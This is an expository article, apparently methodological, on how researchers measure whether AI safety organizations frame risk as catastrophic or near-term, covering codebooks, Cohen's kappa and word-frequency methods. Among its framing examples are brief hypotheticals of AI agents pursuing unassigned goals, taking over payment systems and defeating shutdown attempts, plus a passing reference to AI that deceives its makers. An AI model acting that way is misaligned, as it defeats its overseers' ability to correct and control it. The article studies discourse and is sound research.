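# Measuring how AI safety organizations describe risk in public, and how that changes

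## AI safety organizations and the ways they describe risk

AI safety organizations try to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. They include research and advocacy nonprofits, safety teams inside AI companies, government institutes, and the funders who pay for much of the work. In public they mainly describe AI risk in two ways. Catastrophic framing presents it as mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, while near-term framing presents it as harm that existing systems cause or could soon cause, such as fraud, discrimination or job loss. Many organizations mix the two, and the mix may vary with the year, the audience and the kind of document. Researchers can measure the mix by collecting texts, labelling passages according to written rules and counting the labels. The first difficulty is deciding which organizations' texts to collect.

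### Which organizations count

The nonprofits include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which helped to found the field, and the Center for AI Safety, which organized a well-known 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build AI systems and employ teams concerned with the risks of those systems. The government bodies include the UK's AI Security Institute, which had "Safety" in its name until 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund give grants. An organization can belong to more than one of these groups. The UK institute, for example, also gives grants, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for mathematicians entering the field, lists it among the grantmakers.

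Counts of AI safety organizations and their staff are rough. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists 70 organizations doing technical work and 49 doing policy, governance or advocacy, with about 1,100 full-time staff between them. The author estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and called the figures intuitive guesses. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the post, and another noticed that an organization was listed twice. Companies are especially hard to count because the post includes only teams that work on safety full time, which leaves out engineers who spend part of the week on it.

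Any headcount of the field depends on what counts as AI safety, and people disagree about that. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two views. On the "Safety Conception", research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI, which includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. On the "Catastrophic Conception", the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the first and show that many people in the field talk as if the second were true. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, says it was created mainly because powerful AIs with the wrong goals could be "the greatest risk to our civilization" so far. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, defines AI safety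 as research on unintended behavior in machine learning systems, without mentioning catastrophe.

A researcher's choice of which organizations to include partly determines the result. If a corpus (the set of texts in a study, together with the rules for including them) admits only organizations focused on catastrophic risk, it will contain mostly catastrophic framing, because the organizations were selected for it. Adding groups that study biased hiring software lowers the share of catastrophic framing, even if no organization has changed how it describes risk.

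In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared papers on AI safety with papers on AI ethics, the neighboring field that studies mostly present harms. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of the field's two large conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference to itself, so they extended an older collection with work from 35 labs and individual researchers named in earlier surveys. Words about catastrophic risk appeared only in the safety papers. That probably reflects a real difference between the fields, but some of it must come from the list of labs, and the comparison alone cannot show how much.

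### What framing means

The standard definition of framing comes from the political scientist Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular view of the matter. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A writer can use frames to define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. One sentence may do several of these, though many sentences do none.

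Suppose a bank lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, decide on loans and move customers' money. One organization might write:

> Agents like this already act with little supervision. Their successors could pursue goals that nobody gave them, take over the payment systems that economies depend on and defeat every attempt to switch them off. Governments should stop companies from training stronger models until someone can show that people will stay in control.

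Another might write:

> The agent refuses loans in poor districts more often than the bank's staff did, and it has paid out savings to fraudsters who imitated customers' voices. The bank cut its costs at its customers' expense. The regulator should order an audit and make the bank compensate those customers.

Both passages could be accurate. In the first, the problem is loss of control, the cause is the training of ever stronger models, and the remedy is a halt. In the second, the problem is unfairness and theft, a bank is to blame, and the remedy is an audit. The first passage doesn't mention customers, and the second doesn't mention future systems. Entman thought that what a frame leaves out may matter as much to an audience as what it includes. He illustrated the effect of selection with an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, in which 72 percent of subjects chose a disease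 program that would save 200 of 600 people. Only 22 percent chose the same program when the description said that 400 would die.

Entman complained that coders often treat all the messages in a text as equally prominent, so that a headline about extinction would count no more than a footnote about it. He also placed frames in four locations: the communicator's mind, the text, the reader's mind and the wider culture. A study of documents covers only the text, so it can't establish whether an organization's staff still fear extinction after it drops the word, or whether readers pay attention to the word when it appears.

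### The usual story, 2014 to 2026

Alan Turing predicted as early as 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Accounts of the modern debate often begin in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) disputes his conclusion but calls the book the most comprehensive philosophical case for it. Also in 2014, Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", a phrase that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote in a review of the academic literature on the subject.

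Two public appeals followed the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in AI training and asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the world should give priority to reducing "the risk of extinction from AI", as well as dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. In September Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning to the European Parliament.

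The theme continued afterwards. In November 2025 OpenAI described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", in a post that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). By September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling their own models dangerous, amid a dispute over their motives.

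In the usual account, catastrophic language started at the fringe, entered politics in 2023 and returned with more force in 2026. That account may well be right, but it rests on a few famous documents that people remember because they were striking, and these are weak evidence of how the average grant call described risk in 2019. Commentators also disagree about when the subject reached the wider public. In a paper finished in 2025, Bareis and colleagues described it as being at the forefront of public debate, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported its spread beyond the labs as news that September.

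Some of the documents also fit the story badly. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a founding technical paper published in 2016 by Dario Amodei (now head of Anthropic) and colleagues, was about "unintended and harmful behavior" from poor design, and it set the early research agenda in those terms. In the press release for the 2023 extinction statement, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks before turning to the risk to human existence. A coder who labels only the one-sentence statement will therefore record purely catastrophic framing, while one who labels the whole release will record both immediate and catastrophic risks.

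Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, claims that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never list societal collapse among the risks of AI. Anyone can check this by reading the documents. But a change in what officials write doesn't show that safety organizations have changed what they write. MIRI was warning of catastrophe long before 2023, so officials may have started to quote people who had been saying the same thing for years.

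### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

The balance of framings matters to more than specialists because critics think that one framing does damage. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, collected the objections to the 2023 appeals. Critics said that the risks were speculative and that the warnings diverted attention from real harms, were a maneuver to avoid regulation, would deprive society of AI's benefits, and fed hype. The argument has continued because of the objections about diverted attention and avoiding regulation.

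The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research funding and attention are limited, so worry about one thing diverts them from another. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, said in November 2025 that "AI is already killing us today", and named lost jobs, surveillance, false information and concentrated power as the ways it does so. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more theoretical argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch. They argue that people who multiply even a 1 percent chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live cannot treat extinction and present harms as comparable, because the result outweighs any harm confined to the present. This argument holds against people who reason that way, but it doesn't apply to anyone who fears that AI could kill people alive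 today and gives no special weight to future generations.

Kayser-Bril, who writes for AlgorithmWatch, compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who asked for more research into a harm that was already visible. In his account, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, AI executives pointed to a future harm so large that discrimination and deepfakes look small beside it. He thinks they more likely noticed the story's power and used it than planned it together. His evidence is thin, consisting mostly of timing and motive. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, in which ChatGPT brought in investment that then gave people more reason to worry about extinction.

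Defenders of warnings about future AI risks deny that anyone has to choose between those risks and present ones. The philosopher Huw Price answered a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asking why we should not care about both kinds of risk and the links between them. Sætra and Danaher give the example of a chemicals company, which must prevent spills this year and also prepare for the day its whole business model fails. They say competent managers do both, in proportion to the risk. They concede that the critics have a point if public or regulatory attention is scarce, which is a question of fact.

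In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether existential risk narratives distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all, mostly Americans, with 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the second and third studies, how likely and how large in impact those outcomes would be.

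Existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not reliably fall. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values for the large number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
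|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the −0.42 result looks like distraction. Its p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category. In that study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of which headlines they had read.

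This is decent evidence against the idea that readers who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. It is less informative about Riedl's worry, because the participants saw a few headlines once and could rate every risk highly, whereas legislators have limited time and funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Institutions don't fill in surveys, but their priorities can be studied through the documents they publish.

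### Four kinds of text

Most of what an AI safety organization publishes about risk falls into four kinds, each with its own author and reader.

| Text | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Leaders and communications staff, usually unsigned | The public, journalists, donors, job applicants | Explaining what the organization is and why it matters |
| Grant call | A funder's program staff | Researchers in search of money | Drawing proposals of a certain kind |
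| Policy submission | Policy staff, sometimes lawyers | Officials who have asked for comments | Changing a law, a rule or a plan |
| Research paper | Named researchers, often from several institutions | Other researchers and reviewers | Reporting a result |

A document's purpose shapes its language, whatever its author believes about risk. Officials choose the questions in a consultation, so a submission about hiring software will contain little on extinction. A technical paper on how to make a model resist attacks may contain neither framing. Grant calls describe work the funder wants done, often without spelling out the danger behind it. Loi and colleagues quote one from OpenAI for research on "the alignment and safety of superhuman AI systems", and another from the UK's Alignment Project, which warns that today's methods "are likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". Both calls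 concern future systems without mentioning a catastrophe, so two careful coders could easily disagree on how to label them.

Different kinds of documents are also hard to compare across years. An organization's 2019 website and its 2025 policy submission will use different language, but they also address different readers, so a researcher can't attribute the change to time alone.

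## Defining catastrophic and near-term framing so that texts can be coded

"Catastrophic" describes how bad a harm would be, and "near-term" describes when it would happen. A harm can be both or neither, so it is hard to sort passages into these two categories.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found a similar problem with the terms "near-term" and "long-term", which researchers use to divide up the study of AI's effects on society. Writers used them to mean four different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. As a result, some people who disagreed were arguing about different things. For example, when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence, he cited a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied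 that Bostrom's argument never depended on superintelligence arriving soon.

### Severity, date, cause and evidence

Four dimensions matter most for coding warnings about AI: how severe the harm is, when it happens, who or what causes it, and whether the author supports the warning with an argument or a demonstration. This list overlaps with Prunkl and Whittlestone's but adds cause.

Coding severity requires a threshold, and researchers set it at different levels. In *Unmitigated?*, a study of what large companies disclose about AI, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. A market crash could pass that threshold without killing anyone. In a companion survey, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual.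 With a threshold this low, most warnings about AI could count as catastrophic. The threshold for existential risk, meaning extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers, is much higher.

The date of a risk is ambiguous because the AI and the harm can have different dates. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that algorithms already in use could entrench inequality for a very long time, so much of the effect of a near-term system would be long-term. A coder needs to know which date to record.

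*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) follows earlier work in distinguishing three causes of AI risk. Misuse is deliberate harm by a person using an AI tool. In an accident, the system itself behaves in a harmful way that nobody expected. Structural risk comes from the way AI changes the world around it, as when governments in an arms race neglect safety. For coding, these causes correspond roughly to a human misuser, the AI and an institution.

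Evidence is the dimension that sceptics most often attack. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Reporting what a model did in a test is a different kind of argument from reasoning about systems that nobody has built. Writers on LessWrong make a related distinction between abstract and tangible risks.

The four often go together. A typical warning about extinction concerns future systems, blames the AI itself and rests on argument, and for such passages the simple pair works well enough. Other warnings break the pattern:

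| Warning | Severity | Date | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models could help someone make a bioweapon that kills millions | Catastrophic | Now | Human misuser | Demonstration if the author cites a test, otherwise argument |
| A future superintelligence could take control permanently | Catastrophic | Later | The AI itself | Argument |
| A hiring tool rejects older applicants | Lesser | Now | Institution | Demonstration |
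| In thirty years, automation could leave most office workers without jobs | Lesser | Later | Institution | Argument |

The bioweapon warning is both near-term and catastrophic, and the one about office workers is neither. Companies do write about bioweapons this way. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) quotes Anthropic's plan to test whether its models could "significantly enhance the abilities of non-experts or experts" in creating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

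Suppose an organization wrote mainly about superintelligence in 2020 and mainly about bioweapons in 2025. The date and cause of the risk it describes have changed, but the severity has not. If coders must choose one label, filing bioweapons under "near-term" would make the organization seem to have moved away from catastrophe, while filing them under "catastrophic" would make it seem not to have changed at all.

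### Catastrophe that builds up slowly

Some texts connect present harms to an eventual catastrophe, so they don't fit a simple choice between catastrophic and near-term framing. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk, the familiar kind, is the risk that an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Accumulative risk builds up from smaller, survivable disruptions that weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

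Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals control networks of hacked household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Many ordinary systems each damage part of society and the damage compounds, whereas in the paperclip story a single system reaches everything at once.

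Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could spread worldwide, but it is less convincing on why nobody would ever recover. To the objection that such a process is too complicated to predict, Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and a reason to monitor how harms interact.

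Coders need a rule for passages influenced by that argument, though they don't have to settle it. Nearly every element of the 2040 scenario would count as near-term framing if it appeared alone. The safest rule is to label only the outcomes that the author names. Under this rule, a paragraph about deepfakes in elections is near-term, and it is also catastrophic if the author presents deepfakes as a step towards the collapse of civilization. Without such a rule, a coder persuaded by Kasirzadeh would label passages as catastrophic even when the author mentions only near-term harms.

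Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe existing AI as a possible "risk factor", something that makes another disaster more likely or harder to respond to without being the disaster itself. The usual example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A codebook could give passages that describe AI this way their own label, "contributes to catastrophe", so that later users can decide how to classify them.

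### The MIT taxonomy

Another approach is to code each warning by its subject instead of as catastrophic or near-term. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorted them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a researcher who uses a single framework as a codebook will probably miss many risks.

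Researchers have already used the taxonomy in this way. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied the seven domains to harms reported in news from six countries. In the United States, right-leaning outlets most often covered malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning outlets most often covered socioeconomic and environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues applied all 24 subdomains to 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination as a risk and 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. These separate figures are more informative than a single figure for "near-term" risk. However, they are weak evidence about the best-known AI safety companies, because the sample included only companies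 listed on a stock exchange, which excluded several leading developers.

The taxonomy is a poor measure of catastrophic framing because it doesn't record severity. One subdomain combines malware, autonomous weapons and biological weapons, so a company that warns about hackers gets the same label as one that warns about an engineered plague. This subdomain was among the five that companies acknowledged most. A warning about biological weapons also fits a second subdomain, on AI with dangerous capabilities, and Slattery and colleagues permit such overlaps.

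They also provide a causal taxonomy, which classifies risks by whether a human or an AI causes them, whether the harm is intended, and whether it occurs before or after the system is deployed. The frameworks attributed 42 percent of risks to AI systems and 38 percent to humans. The timing category can't replace the date dimension, because a takeover in 2060 and a biased loan decision this morning both come after deployment.

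*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues for describing risks along several dimensions instead of placing them in fixed categories, a change with precedents in psychiatric diagnosis. Coders can do the same by recording each dimension in a separate field.

### Writing the codebook

A codebook has to specify the unit of text that gets a label. Coding whole documents is quick, but a report with ten pages on fraud and one on extinction then gets a single label. Coding single sentences is difficult because they often make no sense alone. For example, "This could happen within five years" depends on the sentence before it. Paragraphs are a reasonable compromise for most websites and policy submissions. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) adapted a scheme designed for whole documents to spans, which are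 stretches of text chosen for their content. Researchers gave a span several labels where needed and flagged doubtful cases for the team, and an editor checked samples from the whole corpus.

For each paragraph, coders could fill in these fields:

| Field | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Severity | Mass death, extinction or permanent loss of control; lesser harm; not stated |
| Date of the AI system | Existing or expected soon; later; not stated |
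| Cause | The AI itself; human misuser; institution; not stated (more than one allowed) |
| Evidence | Demonstration; argument; none |
| Stance | Author endorses the warning; reports someone else's; rejects it |
| Prominence | Main point; passing mention |

After coding the fields, the researcher uses them to derive the framing. A paragraph is catastrophic if its severity has the first value, and near-term if the AI system exists or is expected soon. Both labels also require that the author endorses the warning. The bioweapon paragraph gets both labels, and the researcher can report the overlap. Anyone who prefers another definition can apply it to the same fields without rereading the texts.

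A paragraph may contain two warnings, such as one about voice fraud and one about extinction. Coders can split the paragraph or fill in the fields once for each warning. If they have to choose the "main" risk, the percentages add up to 100, but the results don't show that many organizations mix near-term and catastrophic warnings.

The stance field is for authors who mention a risk only to dismiss it. "Talk of extinction is science fiction, and it distracts us from discrimination" contains the word "extinction", but its author is arguing against catastrophic framing. Saeri and colleagues deal with this by defining acknowledgment as recognizing that a risk exists or is relevant, whether or not the company describes a response. Reported warnings are harder to code because an organization that writes "many experts fear human extinction" may be endorsing the fear or only describing it, and the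 coders will have to use the surrounding text.

Coders also need a rule for passing mentions. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents on a scale of 1 to 3 for how fully they covered each MIT subdomain. To be rated as having good coverage, a document needed clear and specific references and at least several sentences of description. Under a similar rule, a text that only includes "catastrophic" in a list of ten risks would not count as much as one with a chapter on the subject.

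### Measuring agreement

Careful coders will still disagree, and the simple percentage of passages on which they agree flatters a codebook, since two people who labelled at random would sometimes match. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders read 100 passages, each labels 30 of them catastrophic, and they agree on 80:

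| | Coder B: catastrophic | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: catastrophic | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: other | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If they had labelled at random at those rates, both would have chosen "catastrophic" with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 and "other" with probability 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which researchers conventionally call moderate.

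Both coders would report that 30 percent of the corpus was catastrophic, but they agreed on only 20 of the 40 passages that at least one of them labeled catastrophic. Unreliable labels can therefore produce an overall share that looks reliable, which becomes a problem when someone asks which organizations or topics account for that share.

Raw agreement is even more misleading when a label is rare. If two coders each label 5 of 100 passages as catastrophic and agree on 94 of the 100, the agreement expected by chance is 0.905 and kappa is only 0.37. Catastrophic passages could easily be that rare in consultation responses about hiring software.

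A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are good, because colleagues who trained together can make the same mistake. Agreement with coders from outside the team is a better test, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their taxonomy this way.

### Seventy-four Swedish opinion articles

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, coded newspaper opinion articles by hand. They searched a Swedish press archive for pieces from January 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI, and kept 74 of the 318 they found, dropping those that mentioned it only in passing. Three academics with doctorates in economics, computer science and political science divided up the articles, with authors' names removed. For each, they wrote a one-sentence summary, chose a topic label and a risk category, and gave a reason for the category. Risk had to be part of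 the article's core argument.

A study of articles on Swedish opinion pages classified 11 as long-term risk, 31 as short-term risk and 32 as no risk. Academics wrote 8 of the 11 long-term articles, and politicians and nonprofits wrote none. After the release of ChatGPT, articles on short-term risk increased most, and those on long-term risk increased more modestly. This is mild evidence against the idea that ChatGPT caused a large increase in talk of extinction everywhere, although the study is not about AI safety organizations.

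The numbers are small enough for one person to affect them. One mathematician wrote four of the long-term articles, and without those the category would be more than a third smaller. The published breakdown by type of author also contains errors. For example, its entries for politicians add up to 12, but the total given is 14.

The categories mix date, evidence and severity. Short-term risk meant a concrete problem "here and now", while long-term risk meant hypothetical scenarios, existential threats or both. One article accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette because ChatGPT was only a small step from human-level AI. The coders classed it as long-term risk, although its author was warning of a danger that might arrive soon. A warning that today's models could help make a bioweapon might have fit either category.

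Bruinsma and colleagues divided 74 articles among three coders, with one reader per article. They suggest that having three coders should make the results more valid, but that would require the coders to have read the same articles. Without that overlap, nobody can calculate a kappa or tell whether the economist had a lower bar for "long-term" than the political scientist. One article's title translates as "Scare talk about AI hides the real problems", which suggests that it raised a distant danger in order to dismiss it. One of the coders had co-written that article, so the team sensibly gave it to another coder, but the scheme had no category for rejecting a risk.

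### Seventy-five company documents

De and colleagues instead used critical discourse analysis, in which researchers read texts closely to see how language creates authority and power. They chose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because their chatbots are widely used. They then used Google to search each company's website for seven words (harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation) and collected the top 25 results for each company. The 75 documents were 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

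The first author drafted codes from a sample and refined them with the second author. Both then independently coded five more documents per company and revised the codebook, a step they repeated twice. The first author then coded everything. They report no kappa, which is common in interpretive work because it aims to find patterns rather than estimate how often they occur.

They found that the companies described safety as a responsibility shared with users and governments, but did not make clear who would be accountable for actual harm. The risks the companies discussed ranged from bias to bioweapons and AI that deceives its makers. The companies also explained safety through analogies. Anthropic compared testing AI to monitoring radiation at nuclear power stations and test-flying new aircraft, while Google imagined a robot barista that throws the coffee because it has been told to deliver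 it as fast as possible.

Counting words would overlook much of this. The comparison with nuclear power suggests a disaster without naming one, so a search for "catastrophe" or "extinction" would miss it. Counting can also mislead when the word does appear. Anthropic wrote of "the cause of catastrophic risk prevention" while arguing that regulation should be "surgical" and avoid unnecessary burdens. A program would record only the catastrophic framing, whereas a reader can see what the company wanted the warning to achieve. Close reading also reveals omissions that a word count can't, such as the missing account of who pays when something goes wrong.

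The interpretation depends on who is reading, though. De and colleagues began from a critical view of corporate power and call their readings situated. Another team might see ordinary caution where De and colleagues see companies avoiding accountability. Without frequencies, it's also hard to tell whether a quotation is typical or merely vivid.

The study is of little use for measuring trends, as De and colleagues recognize when they call for research that follows companies over time. They analyzed the documents together, though these include an OpenAI post from when GPT-4 was its latest model and a report covering most of 2024. Sorting the documents by date wouldn't solve the problem, because the team finished collecting in July 2025 and Google's ranking at that time determined which older pages they found. A 2023 post that people still linked to was more likely to be included than a forgotten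 one, and a page that the company had deleted couldn't be included.

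## Counting words

Researchers can use word counts to check whether a phrase is typical, which they can't learn from a close reading of 75 documents. Counting takes little work even across everything that dozens of organizations have published in ten years, which is more than anyone can read. The researcher writes a dictionary, a fixed list of words that serve as signs of a framing, and a program finds every occurrence. Anyone with the same texts, list and program will get the same numbers, whereas human coders may code the same text differently.

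### From a word list to a graph

A dictionary for catastrophic framing might contain "extinction", "existential", "catastrophic", "superintelligence" and "loss of control". One for near-term framing might contain "fraud", "discrimination", "deepfake" and "unemployment". All the later results depend on these lists, but King, Lam and Roberts (2017) showed in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* that people write them very badly. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) says that two researchers will probably write very different lists, and warns of bias when the choice of words is related to the thing under study. In a study of change, the main danger is that someone who writes a list in 2026 will think of the words people use in 2026. Talk of catastrophe may then seem to grow only because the list fits recent texts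 better. Taking candidate words from texts of every year reduces this problem.

Next, the researcher merges word forms, so that "catastrophe", "catastrophes" and "catastrophic" count as one concept. Software can reduce plurals and conjugated verbs to their basic form, but a person has to decide which related words belong together. Merging can also add irrelevant uses to the count, such as "catastrophic forgetting", a technical term for a neural network losing old skills as it learns new ones.

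The program then counts how often the words appear and divides by the total number of words the organization published that year. The graph should show this rate. Suppose an organization used its catastrophic words 30 times in 60,000 words in 2022 and 60 times in 200,000 words in 2024. The count doubled, but the rate fell from 5 to 3 per 10,000 words.

One long report that repeats "extinction" on every page can still produce a peak. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), a study of words that AI models overuse, limits this effect by taking a short window of fixed size from each text and recording only whether a word appears in it. A researcher could similarly split an organization's documents into 500-word passages and report the share that contain a word about catastrophe.

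### Finding words that separate two periods

A dictionary finds only the words that its author thought of. The alternative is to compare how often every word appears in two sets of texts and find the largest differences. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) used US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000 to show how easily this goes wrong. Subtracting one party's raw counts from the other's made "the", "of" and "and" look Republican, because Republicans had spoken more. Subtracting proportions still favored very common words. Ratios favored rare words. The odds of using "April" were 7.4 times higher for Republicans, which ranked it above "baby", at 5.4 times.

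Their solution was to take the logarithm of the ratio and discount it when the word is rare. To compare a later period (1) with an earlier one (2), the researcher first calculates the log-odds ratio of each word:

δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

Here y is the number of times the word occurs in a period and n is the total number of words in that period. The small number a, added to every word's count, prevents infinite ratios when a word is absent from one period, and A is the sum of these additions over the whole vocabulary. The researcher then divides by the approximate standard error:

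z = δ / √(1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a))

Suppose an organization published 100,000 words in each period, drawing on a vocabulary of 10,000 different words. With a = 0.5, A is 5,000.

| Word | Earlier count | Later count | δ | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6,000 | 6,100 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1.0 |
| catastrophic | 40 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 4.3 |
| paperclip | 0 | 3 | 1.95 | 1.51 | 1.3 |

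"The" gained the most occurrences and "paperclip" has the largest ratio, but "catastrophic" has by far the highest z-score. Researchers often use 1.96 as a cutoff, but in a vocabulary of 10,000, as many as 500 words could pass it by chance. The score is therefore better for choosing words to investigate than for proving that the use of any one of them changed. The formula also treats each word as an independent draw, which exaggerates the evidence when most of a word's occurrences come from one document.

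Monroe and colleagues got better lists by giving each word its own a, in proportion to how common it was in Senate speeches on many topics. For speeches on abortion, this removed "the", "you" and "not" from the top 20 Republican words and brought in "infant" and "brutal". For a safety organization, each word's a could be based on how common the word is in the whole corpus. Monroe and colleagues also recalculated the score over a moving window of dates. "Iraq" was neutral in defense speeches before September 2001, became a Republican word afterwards and then moved towards the Democrats as the war went on.

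A word may distinguish two periods only because the later one contains more research papers. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), which uses the measure to study AI agents, calculates z separately on two sets of tasks and ranks words by the lower score. Taking the same precaution with websites and papers would leave only words whose use changed in both.

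### OpenAI's public texts, 2015 to 2025

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, used a dictionary to follow one company for almost ten years. They collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025, and reviewed 180 publications, mostly preprints. They converted the text to lower case, reduced words to their basic forms and removed common words such as "the". Their dictionary grouped terms into 75 concepts, with "safe", "safely" and "safety" as one. They then counted nine of the main concepts in the web articles by year:

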